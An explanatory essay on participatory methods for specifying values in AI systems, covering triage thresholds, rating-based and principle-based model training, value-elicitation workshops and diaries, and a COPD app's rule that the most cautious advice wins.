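# Participatory methods for specifying values in AI systems, including with people who distrust AI

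## What it means to specify values with the people affected

Participatory methods for specifying values involve the people who use an AI system or live with its effects in deciding what the system should protect, what it may trade away and when it should refrain from acting. Researchers and developers have tried interviews, design workshops, citizens' juries and large online deliberations. What participants say may become a number in a program, a written principle or training data for a model.

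A small decision shows why values need specifying. A woman tells a health app that she has hardly slept for four nights, has never felt better and is about to put her savings into a business. Should the app tell her to see a doctor, and how soon?

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on questions of this kind, using 112 invented psychiatric cases and four possible answers, from routine care to immediate assessment. The chatbots gave too slow an answer in 23 of 415 emergency trials. Of their 786 errors across all trials, the other 763 were too urgent. The chatbots ranked the cases in much the same order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between the four answers. Those that missed fewer emergencies also tended to give too urgent an answer in more of the other cases. Some of this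 was miscalibration, because a fixed rule for relabelling each chatbot's answers raised accuracy without causing more missed emergencies. However, the patients were simulated, and two of the authors work for Microsoft, which sells health chatbots.

Even if someone completely repaired the miscalibration, so that the app's estimate p of the chance of an emergency was right, the app would still have to decide whether to send the woman to a doctor. If M is the harm of missing an emergency and F is the harm of a needless visit, sending her is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a missed emergency is 19 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold for sending her is 5%. If it is only 4 times as bad, the threshold is 20%. Better data will improve the estimate of p, but no amount of data will determine how much worse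 a missed emergency is than a needless visit.

*Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews tuberculosis screening software that scores chest X-rays to pick out people for a laboratory test. In one Philippine project, raising the cut-off score from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the share of tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. These are rough estimates, since most people with low scores never had the laboratory test. Whether the higher cut-off is better depends on what a test costs, what else the clinic could do with the money, and how bad one considers an untreated infection.

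Even an error rate depends on a judgement about what counts as an error. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) warned that the consumer tool ChatGPT Health may fail to send people to emergency care in many serious cases. The underlying study put the failure rate at 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that this figure rests on four cases in 16 versions each. They gave the same four cases to six other models, which failed 17% of the time in the original exam format and 50% of the time when they could reply in free text. Every free-text "failure" had told the patient to get help the same day, so someone had to decide whether that was soon enough.

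*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes an arrangement in which developers show clinicians the number of alerts and the share of true cases caught at several thresholds, and the clinicians choose a threshold. Chen and colleagues think that affected communities should also take part. The older mathematics of medical decisions offers little help with who should decide, because, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) note in *The threshold model revisited*, the original model did not explicitly take the decision-maker's values into account, let alone the patient's.

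### Values and preferences

A value is whatever a person or group considers important in life, such as privacy, autonomy or relief from pain. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025) use this broad definition in their work on an app for people with chronic lung disease, and they distinguish value identification from value specification. Value identification means finding out which values are at stake in a particular use of a system. Value specification means settling what a value means in that use, how it ranks against others and what behaviour it requires. Autonomy, for example, may mean free speech to a journalist and a say in the choice of treatment to a patient, so agreeing that an app should "respect autonomy" does little to settle how the app should behave.

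A system's stakeholders are the people whose values are at stake. They include direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it, such as a nurse whose waiting room fills up when a health app starts advising more people to seek care.

A preference is less informative than a value because it only ranks one option above another. Suppose a rater sees two replies to the sleepless woman and picks the one that says "call a doctor today". The rater may have put safety first, found the other reply cold, or thought that no machine should give advice about mental health and liked the reply that handed the matter to a human. The choice is the same in each case, but the right reply to the next patient would depend on the reason for it.

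*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships. An observer cannot tell from that choice whether the person is acting from ambition or social pressure. Edelman and colleagues argue that collecting more choices does not solve the problem, because the number of possible comparisons is infinite. Anyone who wants to learn whether a person values honesty must already know which comparisons would test it, such as truth against kindness. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) deals with options that a person cannot rank at all. In these cases there is no preference to find, and a record of what she eventually did will not show what she cares about. The same paper acknowledges that developers will go on using preference data, partly because there is so much of it.

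*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes preferences as the dominant way to define values, in both theory and practice. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and judged that 79% never define "values" and 82% use preferences as a stand-in. They found no mention of whose values were meant in 91% of the papers. Treating values as preferences is plainly common, even though these figures need some discounting. The readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, and they built their sample from papers citing four well-known works, most of them about training on human preferences, which was bound to raise the 82% figure.

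### Where values enter a system

The decision whether to build an AI system is already a value judgment, made before anyone writes code and often before outsiders are consulted. For *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) examined 56 publications and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. Several interviewees worked in the public sector under laws that already required an AI risk-assessment tool, so stakeholders could discuss how to use the tool but not whether to use it.

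Then somebody chooses an objective. The makers of a health app could aim for fewer missed emergencies, fewer clinic visits or more daily users, and each aim would produce a different app. Edelman and colleagues trace how a user's wish for connection becomes "daily active users" on a social platform and "quarterly revenue" at higher levels.

The next choices are which patients appear in the training examples, who rates the answers and what instructions those raters get. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Participatory AI* that developers shape the behaviour of such systems indirectly, through data, feedback and prompts, which makes it hard for an outsider to find the decision she objects to. Written principles, such as an instruction in ordinary language that the model never name a diagnosis, are easier to find.

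A threshold determines which scores lead to action, and it is often the manufacturer's default. Chen and colleagues report a South African comparison of 12 tuberculosis products in which a threshold of 0.5 caught fewer than half of the cases with one product and 89.1% with another. A clinic that keeps the default accepts a trade-off that someone else chose, without seeing what it is.

The last question is what the user can control, such as whether the woman can switch off the warnings or stop the app from contacting her family. Elmqvist and colleagues argue that communities should help decide how much to automate and how much to leave to people, since the right balance depends on the group and the task. But these controls come after the decision to build the app, so a switch for warnings doesn't help someone who thinks the app should never have replaced the telephone line.

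### Training on ratings and training on principles

A language model starts out as a program that predicts how a text continues, and that alone does not make it helpful or safe. The usual remedy is training on human ratings. Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. From a large number of picks, developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. Many use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

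1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model but learns from the same kind of pairs.

If 60 out of 100 raters prefer A and 40 prefer B, the fitted scores put A ahead by about 0.4 points. Training for the highest score then pushes the language model towards A for everybody, so the model hardly reflects the preference of the other 40 raters. The data also don't record why either group chose as it did. The choice of raters therefore matters, because their majority preference shapes the model for all its users. The team that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions admitted that it had matched the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers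 and researchers)", as quoted by Smart and colleagues.

In training on written principles, someone does most of this work by writing a constitution, a list of principles for judging answers. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a model drafts an answer, critiques the draft against a principle and rewrites it. The rewritten answers become training material. A model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace human choices in training the reward model.

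A constitution suits participation because members of the public can read a principle and argue with it, which nobody can do with a hundred thousand clicks. The weakness is that a model must still interpret the words. Edelman and colleagues give the illustrative example of an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur, which a sensible rule against abuse could plausibly cause. Smart and colleagues worry instead that people drop out of the process as models take over the judging. People have most of their influence when the constitution is drafted, so it matters a great deal who drafts it.

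### Three traditions

The methods in use today come from three places, and they disagree about what it means to succeed.

Participatory design grew out of projects that researchers and Scandinavian trade unions ran together in the 1970s, when computers were about to take over skilled work or strip the skill from it. Designers learned how the work was done and workers learned what the technology could do. According to Elmqvist and colleagues, the movement treated technology as a tool under the control of skilled people. It judged a project successful if workers gained real influence over the tools and over their own jobs. Co-design, in which designers and the people affected develop a system together, uses many of the same techniques, but Delgado and colleagues note that it usually leaves out the politics.

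Value Sensitive Design is a method with three kinds of investigation. The conceptual investigation identifies the stakeholders and the values at stake. The empirical investigation studies what those people experience and how they rank their values. The technical investigation examines how particular design choices help or hinder those values. The method succeeds if the finished design supports the values, so a team could meet that standard while making every decision itself. Its attention to indirect stakeholders is a strength, although Delgado and colleagues mention critics who think it makes the task too broad to manage. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026), a study of a proposed wildfire-risk tool for Los Angeles County, makes the more practical complaint that projects may report clearly what a community said without showing how it informed a design choice.

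In deliberative democracy, an idea from political theory, participants receive evidence, give reasons and may change their minds before they decide. Delgado and colleagues describe the theory as a response to methods that simply add up preferences. A poll about the health app would count how many people want more warnings, whereas a deliberating group would first hear about missed emergencies and crowded clinics and would have to answer the people who disagreed. Deliberation succeeds when it produces a reasoned public judgement. That judgement is valuable, but it still has to be turned into a design, and the group may have no power to make a developer follow it.

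### Why involve people at all

One argument for involving the people affected is that they know things developers do not. Somebody who has been through a manic episode may know that the words "seek immediate help" would have made her close the app. This kind of knowledge, which comes from having had a condition or used a service, is called lived experience. The argument is attractive because one can check whether the system improved. But it gives developers no reason to keep asking once they have learned what they need, and it lets them use substitutes that are informative enough. For example, Delgado and colleagues found a project on educational AI that asked teachers to imagine themselves as children.

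A second argument is that people have a right to a say in what governs their lives, even if they have no new information to offer. Having teachers pretend to be children does not satisfy that right. It is hard to decide how far the right extends. Everyone in the emergency queue has a stake in the app's threshold, but nobody can attend every meeting. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees called full participation "an absurd argument" because it would leave participants no time for anything else.

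The remaining argument is that involvement makes a system more acceptable. Elmqvist and colleagues write that Scandinavian workers resisted change less because they had influence over it. They are adherents of the tradition whose history they describe, and the workers were in countries with strong unions, so their account is thin evidence for a hospital or a software company elsewhere. If they are right that influence led to acceptance, a developer who wants acceptance but withholds influence is removing its source.

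Making acceptance the goal can work against both knowledge and rights, though there is nothing wrong with wanting acceptance, since an app that nobody trusts will help nobody. A developer who mainly wants people to say yes has reason to invite those who already like the system, avoid discussing whether to build it, and stop when the objections start. This first shuts out people who distrust AI, meaning that they expect a system, or those who run it, to fail or harm them. They may be right, in which case the developer has also turned away the most useful warning available. Suppose a citizens' jury studies the health app for a weekend and concludes that no clinic should use it. A developer who wanted acceptance would call the weekend a failure, but one who wanted to learn something has done so, and one who thinks patients have a right to a say must take the verdict seriously.

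## Drawing out values in interviews, diaries and workshops

Asking people directly what they value doesn't work very well, because they seldom have words for the values that guide what they do. In a pilot workshop on the app for lung disease, Ziegfeld and colleagues found that participants had trouble naming values and told stories from their own lives instead. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) similarly describes people's tendency to answer questions about their values with goals, rules or slogans.

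Suppose the sleepless woman has recovered, and a researcher asks her what she would value in a health app. She says that her sister would have noticed before she did. That is useful, but it isn't yet a value. The researcher could record it as "safety", which suggests an earlier warning; "family", which suggests a message to the sister; or "human contact", which suggests that the app should hand her over to a person. Every elicitation technique has to turn remarks like hers into values like these, and it matters a lot who does this.

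### Interviews, scenarios and unfinished stories

In a value-oriented interview, the interviewer describes a technology, asks what the person would find acceptable or unacceptable about it, and then asks why. The interviewer prepares some questions but also follows up on whatever the person raises. This produces judgements with reasons, which ratings alone don't provide. The drawbacks Ziegfeld and colleagues mention are that interviews take a lot of time and that interviewees never hear one another's opinions.

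A chatbot can do some of this interviewing more cheaply. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* used a GPT-4 chatbot to ask people what a system like ChatGPT should consider when it answers a contentious question. If someone couldn't think of a personal story, the chatbot could ask about a person they admired. Another prompt turned the answers into a "values card", which describes what the person pays attention to when choosing. The chatbot produced a card for 97% of participants, including people who began with "Abortion is murder", so the right questions can get people past slogans. However, a fluent language model could probably finish a card for almost anyone, so the 97% doesn't show that the cards were accurate.

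Value scenarios are short stories about a technology in use, which researchers write and a group then discusses. They work well for drawing attention to people who don't use the system and to effects that take years to appear. Their weakness is that the writer chooses which problems the story raises, and this can influence which values the researchers find. Ziegfeld and colleagues built all three of their scenarios around responsibility, a theme from an earlier focus group, and responsibility was then among the values they found.

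Story completion leaves more of the writing to the participants. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, wrote a story about two parents ordering a robot nanny from an online shop. The story breaks off while the parents are choosing the robot's personality and other features, and participants fill in the choices. In interviews, participants explained the reasons for their choices, while those writing alone said more about what happened afterwards. Some of the values they raised were general, such as trust and accountability. Others were specific to childcare, such as keeping up a family's language and habits, and a standard list could easily have missed them.

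A story can also influence how people respond. Liao and Muller had the parents copy their friends' settings so that participants would compare their own values with other people's. But some participants rejected the choice in another story, about whether an orchard owner should use robots or migrant workers to pick apples. They proposed people for the most expensive varieties and robots for the rest. A survey that offered only those two options would not have recorded that answer. Liao and Muller had only six individual volunteers and one short group workshop, so their results show little more than that unfinished stories get people talking.

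*My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) describes a questionnaire version. Respondents first wrote a scenario about the effects of chatbots, and the researchers then asked them to think about the values underlying it. This order seems right, because respondents write their story before anyone gives them words for the values in it. However, a writing task favours people who find writing easy.

### The Dutch workshop method

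Begeleidingsethiek, or "guidance ethics", is a more complete procedure. Verbeek and Tijink (2019) describe it in *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek* with four cases, including one about AI in psychiatric care. The Dutch health ministry later commissioned a manual for AI in healthcare (Tijink and de Jongste, 2022), which draws on pilots at three Dutch care institutions in 2020. Tijink and de Jongste write that the method worked excellently in all three, but they also promote it.

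Preparation takes about six weeks and the workshop about four hours. The organisers invite care professionals, patients and their relatives, managers and policymakers, and IT staff. An expert explains the system without giving an opinion on it. The group then lists everybody the system affects, and from time to time the moderator asks participants to consider the case from the viewpoint of someone who isn't in the room.

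Next, participants spend five minutes silently writing down good and bad effects, and then each reads one out in turn so that everybody gets to speak. Tijink and de Jongste put effects before values because nearly everyone has a clear picture of effects from their own work. A co-moderator then presents the values that seem to lie behind the effects. For example, "They know everything about me" becomes privacy, and "I don't know whether the advice is right" becomes trust. The group says whether it recognises these values and whether any are missing, and people put stickers next to the ones that matter most to them.

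Working from the top three values, groups of about five people propose changes to the technology, to the setting in which people use it, or to people's behaviour. Participants then have up to a week to comment on a draft report, and the proposals go to the institution's management. This is much more than most workshops produce, but Ziegfeld and colleagues found the method too unspecific for their purpose because it doesn't determine exactly how an AI system should behave. For example, a group could agree on "safety" and "clearer warnings" without specifying a threshold.

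The method also deliberately leaves out the question of whether to accept a technology. *Guidance ethics approach*, from ECP, the Dutch platform that helped develop the method, contrasts this usual dilemma with the question of how to deal with the technology responsibly. The moderator explains this at the start, partly to be able to refer back to it if the conversation strays. Tijink and de Jongste add that this doesn't make everything permissible. Refusal is a serious position, yet a patient who thinks the hospital shouldn't use the system at all can do little in the four-hour workshop except list the objection as a bad effect, for which the others will then suggest remedies.

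### A diary of misaligned answers

Scenarios and stories ask people to imagine what a system might do to them. A diary starts with something that actually happened. For *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied 12 researchers who used language models as research assistants. Two weeks before a workshop, they gave the participants a form for recording any answer that didn't fit the situation. It had four fields:

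- what the participant was trying to achieve, and why
- where the model's answer departed from what they expected
- what they did about it on the spot
- how it turned out

The participants then met in four workshops of about three hours, one in person and three online, each with three people from similar fields. Each participant presented two diary entries. They worked from what had happened to why it mattered, and then to the value at stake. Each group picked one kind of misalignment and turned it into a goal for how they wanted to work with the model. To move beyond just rewording prompts, they chose pictures as metaphors for dealing with it. One participant chose goat herding over sheep herding, because goats obey less and some wander off. Finally, they designed controls using buttons, sliders and displays.

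Many of the diary entries described obvious errors, such as invented sources and code "fixes" that didn't work. Others described subtler problems, such as a broad request for publications on anti-slavery movements that returned mostly American material. When one participant asked what to do if people became distressed during a study, the model replied that a design that excluded people in the middle of a mental health crisis was not true to the lived-experience approach. A few participants reported that the model had served them well.

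Arzberger and colleagues conclude that people experience misalignment less as an abstract ethical violation than as an unexpected answer or a breakdown in the task or conversation. This is plausible, but the diary form asked for answers that "didn't quite fit the situation", so it was bound to collect ordinary mistakes. More interestingly, participants could use those mistakes to identify values. They repeatedly raised scientific integrity and reliability, as well as personal commitments such as sustainability and care for people. Values for the model, such as consistency, mostly supported values for the researchers' own conduct, such as integrity. One group noticed that reliability and sustainability could conflict.

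When an answer went wrong, most participants who tried to fix it reworded the prompt, though one started a new chat. The group from AI and machine learning was the most willing to keep trying, while a participant from another group had no interest in learning prompting tricks. Participants also designed controls that went beyond rewording prompts, including a world map showing where an answer's material came from, sliders for trading one value against another, and a shared library of good prompts, and one person wanted a button that rudely told the model to shut up.

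Some participants preferred to stop using the model or to use it less, and one proposed a daily limit. Several groups treated stopping or cutting back as a legitimate response to misalignment, especially a group whose goal was to work carefully with vulnerable people. They saw it as a choice that followed from their values. Methods that learn values from users' corrections can miss this choice, because people who stop using the model no longer correct it.

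Arzberger and colleagues recruited 12 researchers through their own academic networks, so the study can't show how common these experiences are, even among researchers. Participants often struggled to derive a value from a bad answer, and then to turn that value into a control. Nobody has built the controls, so there is no evidence yet that a slider between reliability and sustainability would do what its designer wanted.

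### Workshops with the public

*Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops held by University of Southampton researchers in 2024 and 2025. The first two had 8 and 6 participants, including students, priests, journalists and retirees. Participants completed a story that began with waking up to find that an AI agent had done something extraordinary or awful. They also built model agents out of Lego, Play-Doh and magazine cuttings, and described the good and bad effects these agents might have on a community.

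This produced 14 models. In the third workshop, 43 people from government, industry, AI research and non-governmental organisations placed the models on a timeline from 2025 to 2035. They judged whether the agents would work, what they would require and how to improve them.

The first lesson Schneiders and colleagues drew is that meaningful involvement is hard to achieve. It is difficult to recruit a varied group and to make sure that people see what came of their work. Each workshop had new participants, which brought in more voices but meant that the citizens weren't there when the experts discussed their ideas. Their absence may matter because an expert who makes an agent more feasible may remove what its inventor cared about, and only the inventor could point that out.

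They also found that experts and lay people didn't share a vocabulary, even for words like "agent". So they opened the citizens' workshops with a short introduction to AI, but worried that their choice of content had influenced people. They say they are not objective and try to compensate by being aware of their biases, but nobody outside the team can tell whether that worked.

For their last lesson, the researchers propose using feasibility studies, prototypes and repeated rounds of feedback on each idea to get from a Lego model to a system that somebody could build. The third workshop was a first step that produced opinions on feasibility but no working agent.

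### How the method shapes the answer

Lists of values are the most obvious influence on participants' answers. Participants in the lung-disease workshop said that a list sometimes helped them put their values into words. But a list also suggests which answers count. Liao and Muller mention critics who think that a standard list from Value Sensitive Design leans towards western, liberal values.

Tijink and de Jongste let an institution bring in its own core values only after the group has named some, so that it doesn't influence them. However, the co-moderator, who names the values, has studied a different list beforehand to speed up the translation, and so still has a list in mind. Arzberger and colleagues gave out no list, but they encouraged people to stay with the particular case and avoid general words such as "fairness", so their results aren't good evidence that researchers care little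 about fairness.

Facilitators have even more influence, since they often choose the word for a value. In the lung-disease workshop, the facilitator turned stories into value terms and checked them with the participants where possible. The researchers sorted the rest later, without the participants there to object.

Coding on a large scale makes this problem harder to see. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on the user's own computer. Their scheme had 21 values, 12 from the Value Sensitive Design literature and nine that the team developed after reading a sample of posts. They left out posts that the model had placed outside the scheme, which removed only 704 of 73,797. The 21 values may cover nearly everything, or a model given 21 labels may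 nearly always apply one of them.

The human coders in that study agreed closely, with a kappa of about 0.80 to 0.98, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is weak evidence that the labels are right, because the coders could see the model's labels when they made their decisions and worked on the same 400 posts that the team used to refine the scheme. Arzberger and colleagues deliberately calculated no agreement score, on the grounds that values are open to interpretation. Instead, two of them grouped the material separately and talked over their differences. That is defensible, but readers can't tell how far the themes depend on those two people.

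The usual check is to read the translation back to the people who told the stories. In begeleidingsethiek this happens twice, once during the workshop and once with the draft report. The check catches obvious errors, because the woman can say that she was talking about her sister and not about family in general, but it is less good at catching errors that sound plausible.

In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), twenty people texted a chatbot for a month. A language model then inferred their values from the messages and explained them in a two-hour interview. Thirteen participants left convinced that AI can understand human values, yet the model's predictions only moderately matched their answers to a standard 57-item questionnaire. The predictions overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. The questionnaire is an imperfect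 measure of values, and participants did object when the model missed a cultural nuance. But if people can be convinced by a systematically skewed account of their values, a few nods at the end of a long workshop are weak evidence that it captured what participants value.

A stricter check is to use the value to predict what the person would say about a new case, and then ask them. Yun and colleagues tried something close to this by having the model answer questions as if it were the participant. People accepted these answers most readily when the model matched the strength of their opinion as well as its content. If a facilitator has written "safety" for the sleepless woman, they would predict that she wants the warning even when her sister is away, and she can easily say whether she does. Keeping her original sentence next to the word "safety" would also help, because a designer who doubts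 the label could check it against what she said.

### Values fixed before deployment, or adjusted during use

Most of these techniques settle values before a system goes into use. Arzberger and colleagues think this can't be enough, because people often discover what they care about only when a system gets it wrong. They want users to adjust a model's values while using it. They argue that the technology already exists for a system to add a user's choices to its instructions, let a slider steer the model's answers, or filter several possible answers before showing one.

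The OpenClaw posts lend this some support. Ma and colleagues found that values clustered disproportionately around the conditions users set for the agent, such as what it cost, what it could access and when it had to ask permission. Someone who has never run such an agent would struggle to guess in a workshop how much these conditions would matter. However, people who post about OpenClaw on Reddit are not typical users, and the labels have the weaknesses already mentioned.

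If values are fixed beforehand, developers can test a rule before anyone relies on it, outsiders can read it and object, and it is clear who is responsible for it. Arzberger and colleagues acknowledge that adjustment during use puts work on users, some of whom don't want it, but they insist that developers remain responsible for harm. Adjustment during use also gives control only to the person using the system, so the nurse in the waiting room can't change how it behaves.

 

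The threshold for sending someone to a doctor should be settled before release, because a missed emergency can't be undone. Tone and level of detail can wait for the user, who can put up with a chatty tone for a week and then change it. The threshold can also be revised later. Tijink and de Jongste recommend their workshop during development, at introduction and while a system is in use, so a group that includes the nurse could meet again after six months and change it. That would be better than leaving the decision to the woman on her fourth night without sleep, when she feels wonderful and sees no reason for a warning.

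## Turning a value into a decision rule

Before a programmer can build a value such as safety into a health app, someone has to decide which symptoms matter, how bad each one must be before the app acts, and what to do when two symptoms point to different advice.

In 2013, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a value hierarchy that breaks this work into three levels. Values are at the top, followed by norms, which describe what it means to respect a value in a particular setting, and then design requirements, which are specific enough to build. Ziegfeld and colleagues illustrate the hierarchy with their app for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. The value is the patient's well-being, one norm is to minimise shortness of breath, and a requirement is that the app calculates the chance of a flare-up and recommends ways to prevent it.

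None of these steps is a logical deduction. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, gives the example of privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and later delete it. If privacy means control, the app needs a screen where users can choose, and later change, who sees what. If privacy means that information is shared only where appropriate, just as most people tell their doctor things they wouldn't tell their employer, the designers must work out the norms for sharing beforehand and build them in.

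Designers can also build the hierarchy from the bottom up, by asking what each requirement is for. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farming technology, includes the requirement that a system always show users their options. This is meant to keep the system from steering users' decisions, which in turn is meant to protect their autonomy. Someone who dislikes the requirement can then say which of these steps they reject.

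Van de Poel distinguishes four things stakeholders may disagree about: whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means, and what it requires in this design. Ranking values settles only how important each one is. He also thinks designers shouldn't accept stakeholders' values uncritically, because some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race, and that doesn't make discrimination valuable. He would have people examine such values together so that the designer doesn't decide alone.

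Ziegfeld and colleagues complain that the hierarchy comes with little practical guidance on filling it in and doesn't show how values affect one another over time. They developed their own workshops to deal with these problems.

### The Aerial workshops

Ziegfeld and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO wanted to find out which advice people would accept from their app, Aerial, and when. The app combines a 12-item questionnaire with measurements of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature, and a statistical model uses these to estimate the chance of a flare-up. A separate part of the app then chooses the advice, which ranges from breathing techniques to contacting a health professional immediately.

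They began with a focus group of a general practitioner, a practice assistant, a pharmacist and two people with COPD. They turned the group's dilemmas into two fictional patients and the three scenarios about responsibility. Three colleagues from their own institute then spent two hours on them. The colleagues wrote down what the app should do in each scenario and which circumstances mattered, then compared notes.

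Participants debated whether it would be fair for the app to send a smoker to the doctor more often than a non-smoker who looks after himself but might also like a visit for the company. One participant thought that smokers would hide their habit if they felt judged, and that the app shouldn't discriminate by lifestyle. Another pointed out that an app that ignored smoking might relieve symptoms without addressing their causes.

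The researchers derived ten values from the transcripts and notes: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition. To save time, they kept only patient autonomy, patient well-being and pressure on healthcare. These three had been prominent in the discussion and differed in how abstract they were and whose viewpoint they reflected. They dropped fairness, which the argument about smoking had largely been about.

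The researchers then broke the three values down into contributors, which are measurable factors that affect how well a value is met. Pain and stress, for example, are contributors to well-being. A contributor can belong to two values, as social support does to well-being and autonomy, and contributors can affect each other, as when pain disturbs sleep. The researchers took the contributors from the literature, because people who work in healthcare usually know more about which values matter than about validated ways to measure them.

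A pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also has COPD took part in the second workshop, which lasted two and a half hours. For this workshop, the researchers reduced the app's advice to three kinds:

- care at home without medication
- self-treatment with medication
- contacting a health professional today

Participants first chose contributors from a set of cards and agreed on the three most important. They ranked these along an arrow on a gameboard, leaving a wide gap if one mattered much more than the next. For each contributor, they placed coloured poker chips on a five-point scale to show which kinds of advice they found acceptable at each level. Finally, they discussed combinations of contributors and exceptional situations, such as a pandemic.

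The cards didn't include shortness of breath, a frequent symptom of COPD that usually matters more than pain, so the participants wrote it on a blank card. It had no scale, so they used the one for urgency. Three people who knew the disease noticed something within one session that the literature had missed, which is a good argument for including them.

Ziegfeld and colleagues contradict themselves about which contributors made the top three. They first list shortness of breath, lifestyle and therapy adherence (how well the patient sticks to the treatment). A few paragraphs later, they write that the group left lifestyle out because it was too similar to therapy adherence. The group may have changed its mind, but they don't explain the difference. The paper is therefore poor evidence that even these three people wanted lifestyle to affect the advice.

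### The most cautious advice wins

The participants agreed on what to do when contributors point to different advice. The contributor that calls for the most cautious advice decides, because they wanted to prevent illness and be on the safe side. To write this as a formula, let 1 stand for care at home, 2 for medication and 3 for contacting a professional. If x₁ is the patient's level on the first contributor and a₁(x₁) is the advice that this level calls for, and so on for n contributors, the app's advice is

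A = max(a₁(x₁), a₂(x₂), …, aₙ(xₙ))

Suppose a patient is only slightly short of breath but has stopped following the treatment. The levels in this table and the advice for each are invented.

| Contributor | Level (1–5) | Advice at that level | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 2 | care at home | 1 |
| Therapy adherence | 5 (not following treatment) | contact a professional | 3 |
| Lifestyle | 3 | care at home | 1 |

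The highest code is 3, so the app tells the patient to contact a professional. The advice would be the same wherever the group had ranked therapy adherence on the arrow, because the formula doesn't include importance weights.

A weighted sum would use the ranking. Each contributor gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the app calculates

S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃

Suppose the app recommends care at home if S is below 1.5, medication from 1.5 up to 2.5, and contacting a professional from 2.5. If shortness of breath has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, S is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, and the app recommends care at home. If a different ranking gives therapy adherence the 0.6 instead, S is 2.2 and the advice changes to medication.

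However, a serious drawback of the weighted sum is that good habits can partly cancel out a dangerous symptom. Another invented patient has breathlessness that calls for a professional, but good habits and adherence. Even with a weight of 0.6 on breathlessness, S is only 2.2, so the app recommends medication. The group's rule prevents this, which is a strong reason to prefer it. The weighted sum also treats the step from home care to medication as equal to the step from medication to a professional, though nobody in the workshop said they were equal.

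Importance can still influence the group's rule indirectly. Only contributors in the top three count, and participants who consider breathlessness especially important can place the chip for contacting a professional at level 3 instead of level 4. The choice of cards and the placing of chips therefore matter a great deal, but a team short of time could skip the ranking.

The group's rule is less cautious than it looks in one respect, because moderate problems never combine into a referral. If all three contributors call for medication, the advice is medication, even if a doctor would find the combination alarming. In an earlier pilot, participants thought that moderate pain usually calls for medication, but that a patient with moderate pain who isn't following the treatment should see a doctor. The group's rule can produce that result only if poor adherence is enough for a referral by itself.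 The app would then also refer patients with poor adherence who have no pain.

Each added contributor can only leave the advice unchanged or make it more cautious. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each contributor independently triggers a referral to a professional on 5% of days. The app would then refer the patient on about 14% of days with three contributors and about 40% with ten. A team that kept adding relevant factors could end up with an app that sends people to the doctor "for every cough", which a participant in the first workshop didn't want.

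The rule is also incomplete. The formula takes one answer for each level, but participants could place several chips on a level, allowing both medication and a professional, for example. Ziegfeld and colleagues don't say whether to use the mildest acceptable advice or the strictest, and using the mildest would give fewer referrals.

### How far the Aerial study got

Three institute staff took part in the first workshop and three health professionals in the second. One of the professionals was also a patient, but the two patients from the focus group had no part in agreeing the rule. Ziegfeld and colleagues acknowledge this and present the values and rankings as illustrations of a method. The workshops show that a few people can turn broad values into explicit decisions in an afternoon, but they provide very little evidence about what people with COPD want.

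The participants also refused to let staff shortages affect the app's advice, because they thought a shortage shouldn't limit the care a patient gets. That is a reasonable moral position, but it depended partly on their belief that shortages are uncommon in COPD care. One participant said the situation would be completely different for cancer. Even if the app ignores shortages, patients it refers as a precaution will compete for appointments at a full clinic with patients who need them more. The researchers had chosen pressure on healthcare as one of their three values, yet none of the three contributors they list belongs to it. The practice assistant from the focus group, who was absent, might have objected.

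If lifestyle did make the top three, the views from the two workshops also conflict. Under the group's rule, an unhealthy lifestyle can only lead to more care, so smokers might see the doctor more often than non-smokers with the same symptoms. Participants in the first workshop had questioned whether that was fair, but the two groups never met.

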